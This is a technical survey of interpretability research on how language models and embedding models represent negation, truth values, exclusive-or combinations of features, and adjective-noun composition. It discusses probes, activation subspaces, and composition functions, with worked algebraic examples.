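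Researchers looked for two small subspaces at the final token to see what happens to the representation as a whole. Replacing an activation's component in the first subspace with the one from another prompt changes which category of answer is more likely, for example from cities to sports. Doing the same in the second changes which answer within a category is more likely, for example from "Madrid" to "Paris". The researchers found both subspaces using only plain prompts, then measured the effect of "not" in each.

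Negation left the category part largely unchanged and moved the candidate part. Within a category, the candidate part moved in a similar direction even when the original answers differed, and this shift favoured the answer that the model gave most often under negation. This explains how models can almost always produce the right kind of answer and still fail to exclude the answer that was correct before negation.

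### When the correction is too weak

In Gemma 3-12B, the same changes appear when negation fails, but they are smaller. In failures, the head at layer 31 reduced its attention to the subject from 38.1% to 17.2%, which is twice the level that remained in successes. On 606 prompts where the model had repeated its answer, doubling the neurons' response to negation reduced repetition to 58.6%, while removing what selected heads read from the subject reduced it only to 94.9%.

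Yoon and colleagues propose that suppression fails when the model's support for the original answer is too strong. The link between confidence and repetition fits this idea. But when they measured the selected heads' support for the original answer in plain prompts, they did not find stronger support in failures in any of the four models, so the source of the extra confidence remains unclear.

Their remedy is to train the model to make the existing correction larger. For each training question, they compute a target by extending the change in scores:

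target scores = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores)

The method multiplies the shift caused by "not" by a factor β. It uses the smallest β of at least 1 that puts another answer as far ahead as the original answer was in the plain question, up to a maximum of 20. If "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 4 points in the plain question and by 1 in the negated one, "not" has moved the difference by 3. Putting "Paris" ahead by 4 requires moving it by 8, so β = 8/3. Training on one benchmark raised the share of changed answers in Gemma 3-12B from 58.1% to 96.6% on that benchmark, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five. More than 97% of the new answers were still of the right kind. A larger correction is therefore enough for many questions, but the trained model may use a different mechanism from the original.

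### Why the two accounts differ

Both Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues found that information about "not" first reaches the words it modifies and then passes to the end of the prompt in the middle layers. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of factual statements in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, found the same order. It reports that models first combine the negation with information about the relation, and that attention to the subject falls in later layers. These findings are evidence against the idea that models first compute an answer and then reverse it in a late layer.

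The two accounts differ on how much negation relies on suppression, and the difference may come from their prompts. "An animal that is not an amphibian" names the excluded category, and many of the words that fit have something in common, so a vector that promotes mammals or birds is useful. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the excluded word is absent, and the model would have to retrieve it. Paying less attention to "Spain" prevents this retrieval. Almost any other city will then do, and Madrid has no natural opposite that the model could construct instead.

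Zhou and colleagues count the words that attention outputs promote or suppress, whereas Yoon and colleagues measure how the model's preferences change when they restore components. A component that promotes "Paris" and suppresses "Madrid" would support both hypotheses under the first method, but the second method can separate its effects on the two words, as it did with the doubled neurons.

Their explanations of failure are easier to reconcile, because a head that still retrieves "Madrid" despite the "not" could be described as either a shortcut or incomplete suppression. But Zhou and colleagues disabled all attention at the last token from a given layer onwards, while Yoon and colleagues removed what five heads read from the subject, so their results do not establish that the same heads cause both kinds of error.

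### Shift, reflection or complement

Both studies support the idea that a roughly constant shift marks text that contains a negation. A third study suggests that such a marker can be quite general. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, Tariq, Cong and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma-2-27B, using sentences with invented words so that the model could not rely on world knowledge. They found a small set of features at layer 10 that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and they report that changing these features inverted the model's logical state.

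A sparse-autoencoder feature shifts the activation in a fixed direction, so features shared by many forms of negation would shift it similarly for all of them. Invented words have no familiar alternatives, so the features probably don't represent alternatives such as "solid" for "not gas". Removing features in early layers weakened the representations that depend on them by about 40%, so the rest must come from other sources. The much smaller GPT-2 Small performed almost at chance on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present.

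A shift can mark a sentence as negated, but the same shift can't reverse the model's preference in every sentence. Suppose one coordinate measures the preference for "Madrid" over "Paris", with a value of 4 for the question about Spain and −4 for the question about France. The table applies three of the candidate maps for "not" to this coordinate.

| Question | Without "not" | Shift by −6 | Reflection | Projection |
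|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 4 (Madrid) | −2 (Paris) | −4 (Paris) | 0 (tie) |
| Capital of France | −4 (Paris) | −10 (Paris) | 4 (Madrid) | 0 (tie) |

Only the reflection gives a correct alternative for both questions. The shift works for Spain but makes the model repeat "Paris" for France, which matches the pattern of favourite answers Yoon and colleagues found. Their measurements of the candidate subspace also fit the shift better, because negation moved examples in similar directions whatever the original answer was. A reflection would move the two questions in opposite directions.

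The second piece of evidence is weaker because it includes only successful cases. If a shift towards "Paris" makes the question about France fail, that question is left out of the sample, and the remaining examples look more alike than they should. The evidence from favourite answers does not have this problem, because it includes the failures.

Suppression, like projection, reduces the part of the activation that supports "Madrid" without changing the category. But projection removes a component that is already present, whereas the attention heads that stop attending to "Spain" never add it. The heads can do this without a direction for "Madrid", while projection would need a direction for each answer it excludes.

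No single linear map in the table is enough for construction. A model that turns "not a gas" into "solid" and "not in Asia" into "America" makes a different change for each concept. The results stay within the original domain, as in the reweighted complements of Rodatz and colleagues, rather than including everything that is not a gas. The shared shift could trigger this computation the way a function vector does.

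None of the three studies reports testing whether double negation returns the model to its original answer, as it would if these circuits implemented negation as a reflection rather than a shift.

### How people process "not good"

Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about the human brain in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*. The brain should represent "not good" the same way as "bad" if "not" inverts the adjective, and as a weaker version of "good" if "not" mitigates it.

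In the first experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" one word at a time and moved a cursor to rate the meaning on a scale from "bad" to "good". For negated phrases, the cursor first moved slightly towards the adjective's side of the scale, between 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. From 700 milliseconds it moved towards the opposite side. On average, the final rating of "not good" was on the "bad" side but closer to the middle than the rating of "bad". A repetition with 55 people, who received no feedback on their ratings, gave the same main results.

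The second experiment used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The researchers trained a classifier on 26 people's recordings to separate adjectives such as "bad" from adjectives such as "good" in phrases without "not". When they applied it to negated phrases, it identified the adjective correctly more often than chance in several periods between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. If "not" had inverted the adjective's representation, "not good" would have looked like "bad", and the classifier would have done worse than chance.

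Zuanazzi and colleagues trained a classifier on both negated and plain phrases to test whether negation weakens the representation or has no effect on it. Between 130 and 190 milliseconds, the classifier was less accurate for negated phrases than for plain ones. They conclude that negation weakens the representation. The evidence for weakening depends on this 60-millisecond difference and is not as strong as the evidence against early inversion. Accuracy could also fall because responses to negated phrases vary more, even if they are equally strong.

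The cursor moved towards the opposite meaning only after 700 milliseconds, when the classifier could no longer separate the adjectives. The recordings therefore capture an early stage of reading and do not show how the brain represents the final interpretation.

In the family of maps h − a(h · u)u, weakening corresponds to a value of a between 0 and 1. The final ratings cross the midpoint without reaching the opposite, so they correspond to a value between 1 and 2. This is the partial reversal that Hermann and colleagues proposed for "not". A constant shift does not fit the ratings, because "good" and "bad" move in opposite directions.

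Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with people. According to earlier psychological work, people first retrieve the meaning being negated and then use it to decide what to exclude. The early cursor movements towards the adjective fit the first step. They are weaker evidence for the second, because a scale from "bad" to "good" already supplies the alternative, whereas someone asked what is not the capital of Spain has to find one.

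## Negated statements, truth and exclusive-or

A constant shift can mark "The city of Paris is not in France" as negated, and another part of the activation can record that Paris is in France. A model has to combine the two to represent that the whole statement is false. The logical function that combines them partly determines whether a linear probe can read the result.

### What a linear probe can read from two features

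Suppose a network adds a vector u to its activation when A holds and a vector v when B holds. The four cases then lie at the corners of a parallelogram. Let a be the reading of a clean probe for A, which is 1 if A holds and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for B. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of these readings, such as a + b.

| Case | Vector | a + b | A and B | A or B | Exactly one |
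|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| Only A holds | u | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Only B holds | v | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Both hold | u + v | 2 | yes | yes | no |

A threshold of 1.5 picks out "A and B", and a threshold of 0.5 picks out "A or B", so a probe can detect both combinations even if the network has only computed A and B separately.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true if exactly one of A and B holds. Its positive cases, u and v, have the same mean as its negative cases, 0 and u + v, which is (u + v)/2. Every linear probe therefore gives the two groups the same average score, so the positive cases can't all score higher than the negative ones. A linear probe for "or" gets three of the four cases right, so 75% accuracy on balanced data is no evidence that exclusive-or is linearly readable.

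The four cases can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 16 ways, and a straight line can separate the "yes" points from the "no" points in 14 of them. The exceptions are exclusive-or and its opposite. Moving the points within the plane can make exclusive-or separable, but it always makes some other labelling inseparable. With a third dimension, one point can be moved out of the plane of the other three, and a flat surface can then separate all 16 labellings.

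The result for "and" assumes that each feature is either fully present or absent. If two independent features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and count as present above 0.5, the cases with both present fill one quarter of a square. No single straight line can separate this quarter from the rest, because it is the intersection of two half-spaces. The best diagonal line, which is a threshold on the sum of the two features, classifies about 92% of cases correctly.

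### Truth as an exclusive-or

A statement is true if the underlying fact holds and the statement has no "not", or if the fact fails and the statement has a "not". Truth is therefore the exclusive-or of "the fact holds" and "the statement is negated".

Let f be +1 if the fact holds and −1 if it fails, and let the polarity p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The truth value is then

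τ = f × p

A weighted sum of f and p cannot equal their product in all four cases. A model that stores only these two features, each along its own direction, therefore has no direction that separates true from false statements of both polarities. Such a direction exists only if the model computes an extra component with a non-linear step.

### A model with two truth directions

Early truth probes failed on this point. According to Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that a classifier trained on affirmative statements did not work on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues explained the failure by modelling an activation as

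μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the mean for a topic and polarity, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a polarity-sensitive one. Since τp equals f, t_P is the direction of the underlying fact.

A probe built from the difference between the mean activations of true and false affirmative statements has the direction t_G + t_P. The last three columns of the table give the probe's score for each case after subtracting the mean, assuming t_G and t_P are orthogonal and have the lengths shown.

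| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ | t_G = 1, t_P = 2 | t_G = 1, t_P = 1 | t_G = 2, t_P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The probe works on affirmative statements in all three columns. On negated statements, it gives reversed answers if t_P is longer, performs at chance if t_P and t_G are equally long, and works if t_G is longer. Affirmative training data cannot distinguish these cases, because the two directions always appear there as the same sum.

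Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. They made the negated versions by inserting "not". In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On topics left out of training, the AUC for t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the two-direction model predicts.

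Two directions explained more than 60% of the variance between the average true and average false activations across topics and polarities, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. The pattern also appeared in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral families.

A classifier built on t_G and a separate polarity direction reached 93.9% accuracy on new topics. An ordinary linear probe trained on both polarities reached 94.6%, so the decomposition gave no advantage there. It did help on 104 role-playing replies in which the model had clearly lied or told the truth, where the classifier scored 93.8% and the probe 79%. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the same equation to Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, and reported an AUC of 1.0 for t_G within each polarity.

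The general direction also separated true from false statements of the form "It is the case both that … and that …", but this is weaker evidence that the model computes "and". If the final activation merely contained the sum of the two truth values along t_G, two true parts would score 2, one would score 0 and none would score −2. The AUC would then be perfect for both "and" and "or". A single threshold that worked for both would be better evidence, because a sentence with one true part must count as false for "and" and true for "or".

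### How the balance changes between layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities gave almost perfectly reversed answers on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but worked well in the middle layers.

The share of truth-related variance that each direction explained changed to match. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. These stages correspond to the last three columns of the table. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

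They describe the early direction as capturing surface features such as polarity. The algebra suggests a different interpretation, because a direction that follows τp tracks whether the city and country match, whatever the sentence's polarity. The early layers would then represent mainly the match, and later layers would combine it with the "not".

The tasks Poulis and colleagues compared also fit the distinction between readable and unreadable combinations. Probes for the truth of a single fact, or of two facts joined by "and", became accurate in early to middle layers. So did probes for "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which has the same logic as "and". Probes for "exactly 2" out of five cities became accurate much later. No single threshold on the number of true facts can separate two from both one and three. The five-city task also requires more facts,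 which may explain some of the delay.

Probes trained and tested only on negated statements also became accurate early. Polarity is constant in such a dataset, so the probe only has to detect whether the underlying fact is true and invert the answer, which does not require an exclusive-or.

How well a probe transfers from affirmative to negated statements depends on the language model as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that the model matters more than the type of probe, and compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues describe its results as showing strong generalisation across simple logical changes.

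Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that a truth direction fitted to affirmative facts reverses on negated ones in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, this direction had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated facts, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The truth directions fitted separately to affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, this cosine implies that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

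Vicidomini also recovered t_P without polarity labels. The method takes the difference between the activations of a true and a false version of each statement, pools both polarities, and finds the direction along which the differences are largest. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P. The equation predicts this whenever t_P is longer than t_G, because the differences are 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative pairs and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated pairs, and are therefore largest along the longer of the two vectors. t_P is the direction of the underlying fact, although Vicidomini calls it the polarity direction.

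### Separate directions for truth, fact and polarity

Bürger and colleagues subtract a separate mean for each polarity, so their equation has no component for polarity itself. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) looked for all three components together. They used Llama-2-7B and four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". Their method finds directions along which the four versions differ strongly but cancel when added together.

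The first direction separated true from false statements, the second separated statements by the underlying fact, and the third separated them by polarity. Each direction matched a single variable, although the method could have returned mixtures of the three. This result is more informative than the directions' orthogonality, which Schouten and Bloem emphasise, because their method produces orthogonal directions from any data.

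With three such components, the four versions no longer lie in a plane, and a linear probe can decode every logical combination of fact and polarity. The components also give a candidate map for negating a whole statement with "not". The map keeps the fact coordinate and reverses the truth and polarity coordinates, measured from the centre of the four versions. Applying it twice restores the original vector.

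The map also suggests why averaging can make negation look like a constant shift. Negation changes polarity by the same amount for every affirmative statement, but it changes truth in opposite directions for true and false ones. Averaging over equal numbers of true and false statements cancels the change in truth and leaves only the polarity shift. The map describes the structure of the activations, and Bürger and colleagues left tests of how editing the truth subspace changes a model's output to later work.

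### "True" and "false" as imperfect opposites

If a model represented falsehood as the negative of truth, a probe for "is true" and a probe for "is false" would point in exactly opposite directions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested this in 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements included negations and a third category, "neither", for claims about invented things, such as a city that doesn't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a probe for each category to distinguish it from the other two.

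The "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured the effective rank of each pair, which is 1 for exact opposites and 2 for perpendicular vectors of equal length. It averaged 1.73 for a standard classifier and 1.93 for their own method, which selects the informative tokens in a sentence and generalised better.

The third category may explain much of this result. If the average activations for "true", "false" and "neither" form an equilateral triangle, the directions that separate each corner from the other two have a cosine of −0.5 with each other. For vectors of equal length, the usual formula for effective rank gives 1.93, the same as the reported average. The finding therefore supports a separate component for "neither", but a model with that component could still reverse a single direction when "not" turns a true statement into a false one.

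The researchers also intervened on the model by adding a truth direction to the last token of an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is located in". They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random ending. On their standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for their "true" direction, 0.411 for the direction from Bürger and colleagues' method, and 0.155 for the difference between average true and false activations. A general truth direction can therefore influence a model's output as well as a probe's classifications.

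### Exclusive-ors of unrelated features

A model has an obvious use for the exclusive-or of a fact and a "not". In 2024, the researcher Samuel Marks tested whether models also make exclusive-ors readable when they have no apparent use. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that taking exclusive-ors might be common in neural networks, and Marks expected to refute the idea.

He took a set of statements about cities, in both affirmative and negated versions, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the other half. He then trained linear probes on the final-token activations at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. As one would expect, the probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect whether exactly one of these was true, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

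Subtracting the separate averages of affirmative and negated statements made "not" unreadable, but its exclusive-or with "Alice:" remained readable. Marks got similar results with texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". It is hard to see why a model would need to represent whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" is present.

Others had less success. One researcher combined the same prefixes with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes reached above 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their exclusive-or, which a probe for "or" would also reach. Random splits of Marks's first dataset could put a statement in the training set and its negation in the test set, so the two sets were not independent.

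The number of dimensions also limits the claim. N features have about 2ᴺ exclusive-ors, counting those of three or more features, and making all of them readable requires roughly 2^(N/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features. A model could make the exclusive-ors of many pairs readable, but only a small fraction of those of larger combinations.

Marks's results also seem to conflict with the success of ordinary probes. If the exclusive-or of truth and prefix had a component as large as the one for truth, a truth probe trained only on "Bob:" statements would learn the sum of the two and perform at chance on "Alice:" statements, by the same calculation as when t_G and t_P have equal length. But probes transferred well between the two names and poorly from affirmative to negated statements. The component that mixes truth with the name must therefore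 be small, while the one that mixes truth with "not" is large.

### Useful computation or by-product

Models may represent exclusive-ors because they are useful. Shah pointed out that the exclusive-or with "not" may be what a model needs to handle negation. A model could compute it for many features and use only some of the results. More generally, early layers might compute many combinations of features so that whichever ones later layers need are available. Usefulness explains the exclusive-or with "not" better than the one with "banana".

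The other explanation is that exclusive-ors are a by-product of other computations. Two features may share attention heads or neurons, so that the network represents A slightly differently when B is present. The fourth corner of the parallelogram then moves from u + v to u + v + e, where e is a small vector outside the plane. If c is a reading that equals 1 when e is present and 0 otherwise, then

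exclusive-or = a + b − 2c

This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases. The same formula applies if the network uses "A and B" in its own computation and stores it along e. For example, a model may have a feature for "Michael Jordan" that responds only when both names are present. A probe can then read whether exactly one of the names is present, although the model never computed this.

A small interaction is enough to separate the two groups for exclusive-or only if there is little noise. If u, v and e are mutually orthogonal, with u and v of length 1 and e of length 0.1, the gap between the groups is 0.05 for exclusive-or, compared with 1 for A alone. This fits Marks's plots, in which the names and "not" appeared among the three main directions of variation, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth direction onwards.

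Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights to test whether a random network would produce the same result. Probes could still detect the name and the "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or did not exceed 75%. The effect therefore depends on what the model learned in training. This is compatible with both explanations, since useful features can also interfere with one another. Marks favoured a by-product explanation, in which a probe adds up weak signals from many useful features, but was not satisfied with any explanation.

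### Reading composition off a probe

A probe for "A and B" can succeed when the network has only separate features for A and B, so its success does not show that the network computed the conjunction. A successful probe for exclusive-or is more informative because it rules out a plain sum of two yes-or-no features, but it doesn't identify the operation. If the activations for the four combinations of A and B being true or false do not lie in one plane, probes for all 16 true-or-false functions of A and B can succeed, whether the cause is a computed "and", a computed exclusive-or or accidental interference. Comparing how far apart each function's true and false cases lie may help identify the cause, as may testing the probe while varying features that were constant in training.

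A combination that probes can decode also may not affect the model's output. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probe results with the models' own answers in six base models and the assistants developers had trained from them. Probes decoded the truth of negated statements with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and the further training corrected those answers. By the middle layers, the correction was in the activations at the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer.

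*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) uses interventions to study a related combination. If one sentence says that John visited a place and another says that he did not, the two contradict each other. If both have the same polarity, they agree. If they describe different events, neither determines whether the other is true. The model must therefore determine whether the polarities match, which is the opposite of an exclusive-or, and whether the events match.

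The study found a subspace for each of these two comparisons and edited them while the model was running. Editing both produced the predicted answer more reliably than editing either alone. The subspace for matching polarity also worked for other ways of expressing negation, and partly for a more varied collection of sentence pairs. But its effects did not carry over reliably between pairs about the same event and pairs about different events, which they would have done if it represented matching polarity in every context. The controls also do not show whether the two subspaces represent the comparisons themselves or the answer the model is about to give.

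## Modification: how adjectives change nouns

In logic, "and" and "not" work the same way whatever concepts they apply to, but adjectives differ in how they change nouns. A red car is a car, a fake gun is not a gun, and a large ant is smaller than a small elephant. A map for modification therefore has to vary with the adjective, and sometimes with the noun as well.

### What each kind of adjective requires

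Linguists classify modifiers by how the meaning of the whole phrase relates to that of the noun. An adjective is intersective if the phrase covers whatever belongs to both the adjective's category and the noun's, as "red car" covers anything that is both red and a car. It is subsective if the phrase picks out members of the noun's category by a standard that depends on the noun. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon, but if she also plays the violin, she need not be a skilful violinist. An adjective is privative if the things the phrase describes are not members of the noun's category, as a fake gun is not a gun. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) uses these three classes and two more.

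| Class | Example | Meaning | What a map has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | a car that is red | add the same property to every noun |
| Subsective | large ant | an ant that is large for an ant | stay in the noun's category and adapt the change to the noun |
| Relational | electric car | a car powered by electricity | supply a relation that neither word states |
| Modal | alleged thief | someone alleged to be a thief | leave membership of the noun's category open |
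| Privative | toy gun | something that looks like a gun but is not one | leave the noun's category and keep some of its properties |

Intersecting the noun's region with a fixed region for the adjective works only for intersective adjectives. It cannot produce "fake gun", because the result always lies inside the region for "gun", and a fake gun is not a gun. Even "red" is not perfectly intersective, since red hair is closer to orange and red wine is closer to purple.

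### What a plain sum leaves out

Adding two word vectors treats the words as separate evidence about the surrounding text. The sum is the same in either order, so "house guest" and "guest house" get the same vector, although one is a person and the other a building.

A sum also changes every noun by the same amount. Suppose a noun's vector records an animal's typical size and how much that size varies, in millimetres, with (5, 2) for "ant" and (3000, 300) for "elephant". If "large" means one unit of variation above the typical size, a large ant measures 7 mm and a large elephant 3,300 mm. Adding 2 to both sizes would barely change the elephant, and adding 300 to both would make the ant about 30 centimetres long. Multiplying by a fixed number fails too, because the ant has to grow by 40% and the elephant by 10%.

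A matrix can handle both cases by adding the second coordinate to the first:

(size, variation) → (size + variation, variation)

The adjective's rule is then the same for every noun, but its effect depends on the noun's own vector.

### Composition functions

Let a be the vector for the first word, n the vector for the second, and d the number of dimensions. The table lists the main ways to combine a and n.

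| Function | Formula | Distinguishes word order | Effect of the adjective depends on the noun | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + n | no | no | none |
| Weighted sum | αa + βn | yes, if α and β differ | no | 2 |
| Linear map of both words | Pa + Qn + c | yes | no | 2d² + d |
| Elementwise product | a ∘ n | no | yes | none |
| Dilation | (a · a)n + (λ − 1)(a · n)a | yes | yes | 1 |
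| Adjective matrix | An | yes | yes | d² per adjective |
| Sum with tensor correction | a + n + T(a, n, ·) | yes, in general | yes | d³ |

The linear map is more flexible than a sum, but replacing "red" with "blue" still changes its result by the same vector for every noun. The first three functions are therefore all forms of linear factorisation.

The elementwise product multiplies matching coordinates, so (1, 2) ∘ (3, 0.5) = (3, 1). The result depends on the choice of axes, and the operation handles negative numbers badly. If both words have −0.5 in some coordinate, the phrase should probably have a negative value there too, but the product is +0.25.

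Dilation stretches the part of the noun's vector n that lies along the adjective's vector a by a factor of λ. If a has length one, the result is n + (λ − 1)(a · n)a. The same formula gives projection at λ = 0 and reflection at λ = −1. With λ above 1, "red" strengthens any redness the noun already has, but leaves the noun unchanged if its vector is orthogonal to "red".

Baroni and Zamparelli proposed in 2010 representing nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices. A matrix for "fake" could set "fires bullets" to zero for guns and "grows" to zero for flowers, while keeping the appearance of both. However, with 300 dimensions, each adjective needs 90,000 numbers, and a rare adjective may not occur with enough nouns to estimate them.

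### A correction to the sum

Frandsen and Ge (2019), in *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition*, reduce this cost by sharing one three-way array of numbers, or tensor, among all adjectives. Entry k of the correction is

T(a, n, ·)ₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼₖ aᵢ nⱼ

For a fixed adjective, the tensor acts on n as a matrix, so a single tensor produces a matrix for every adjective from its ordinary vector. The tensor has as many entries as d separate matrices, so with more than d adjectives it requires fewer numbers than storing a matrix for each one.

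They derive the formula from a simple model of text. At each point, the topic is a vector c of length one, and a word with vector v appears with a probability proportional to exp(v · c). For an adjective and its noun, one word follows this rule and the other has a probability proportional to exp(n · c + T(a, n, ·) · c). Multiplying the two gives

exp[(a + n + T(a, n, ·)) · c]

Frandsen and Ge prove that, under their assumptions, the constants that make the probabilities add up to 1 hardly depend on the topic vector c. The most probable topic for the phrase therefore points in the direction of a + n + T(a, n, ·).

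Their equations also connect the correction to the lifts behind the sum. In the model, the logarithm of the lift that a phrase gives to a context word w is approximately

v_w · (a + n + T(a, n, ·)) / d

The first two terms are the separate contributions of the two words. The correction adds what they contribute only in combination, which is the role of the dependence terms that a plain sum omits. Frandsen and Ge give the example of "complex number", whose meaning is not the sum of the meanings of "complex" and "number".

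The tensor can be learned from counts of how often the adjective, the noun and a third nearby word appear together. Frandsen and Ge report that the corrected vectors agree better with human ratings of phrase similarity. Their model gives each word one fixed vector, so it does not describe how a transformer builds a phrase.

### Early tests on transformers

In a transformer, attention can move information from the adjective to the noun, so the network could represent a phrase as more than its separate words. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, tested whether five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, did so. They compared the cosine similarity of two-word phrases with human ratings for 3,345 pairs. Averages of the token vectors correlated well with the ratings.

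They then kept only the 410 pairs that contained the same two words in reverse order. People rated the similarity of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81 out of 1, but that of "law school" and "school law" at only 0.38. On these pairs, the correlations fell sharply, often to about zero. Placing the phrases in full sentences helped, but the best correlation was still below 0.3.

A second test used a trained classifier instead of cosine similarity and gave similar results. The classifier had to recognise, for example, "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase of "communication infrastructure" and reject "data infrastructure". When every pair shared exactly half its words, the best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

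The models did well at choosing between senses of a verb. For example, they placed "horse ran" nearer to "gallop" and "color ran" nearer to "dissolve". But "horse" alone is associated with "gallop", so a plain sum could pass this test.

*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* fitted composition functions to 823,000 phrases of all kinds, each split into a left and a right part. For most models and types of vector, the best function was a weighted sum plus a constant vector. The table gives the error for vectors averaged over all tokens. This error is the cosine distance from the prediction to the phrase's vector, divided by the distance to a random phrase's vector. A value of 1 is no better than chance.

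| Model | Sum | Left part alone | Right part alone | Weighted sum plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| DeBERTa | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Copying the right part beat the sum in every model and came close to the fitted function in most of them. This is probably because of how the phrases were split. "Could make up his mind" splits into "could" and "make up his mind", so the right part contains four of the phrase's five words, and the averages for the phrase and its right part have to be similar.

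People in the study also rated how well the meaning of each phrase follows from its parts. The 1,001 phrases included idioms such as "gravy train" and ordinary phrases with the same grammatical structure. If the fitted function captured how meanings combine, it should predict idioms less accurately than the ordinary phrases. The correlation between its accuracy and the human ratings was at most 0.19, and close to zero for five of the eight combinations of model and vector type.

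### Addition in newer embedding models

Results look much better for newer models built to turn text into vectors for search. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) compared embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI with BERT. They used 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog", and phrases made by combining 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, from "red ball" to "metal papaya".

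For each compound, they encoded the two words and the whole compound separately, then measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors of the whole. Ridge regression is the linear map of both words, fitted with a penalty on large coefficients. The last column shows how well the similarities for the sum separate from those between random pairs of compounds. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

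| Model | Sum, compounds | Product, compounds | Ridge regression, compounds | Sum, adjective-noun phrases | Separation from random pairs, sum, compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | −0.038 | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | −0.042 | 0.914 | 0.893 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.001 | 0.767 | 0.703 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | −0.610 | 0.932 | 0.838 | 0.289 |

On compounds, BERT has the highest similarity for the sum but by far the lowest separation, because its vectors for random compounds are also very similar.

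A small neural network did no better than ridge regression, which suggests that non-linear terms add little. Nagar and colleagues mention a held-out test set only when describing the neural network, so ridge regression may have beaten the sum partly because it was fitted to the compounds it was tested on.

Weighted sums and dilation scored within about 0.003 of the plain sum. Dilation may score so close because it gives nearly the same vectors as the sum. If all vectors have length one, dilation with the fitted λ of 4.54 for OpenAI's model gives exactly a + n when the two words have a cosine of 0.28, and it stays close to the sum if most pairs have a cosine near that value.

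The separation scores are also too close together to rank the better functions. In the three newer models, every function except the product scored between 0.818 and 0.831. One common version of the measure, which uses natural logarithms and a square root, has a maximum of 0.833. If Nagar and colleagues used that version, these scores are close to the maximum.

### Composition or shared words

The random pairs are a weak baseline because two compounds picked at random rarely share a word. "Book" plus "store" should be closer to "bookstore" than "seashell" is to "turtleneck", even if the encoder records only which words are present.

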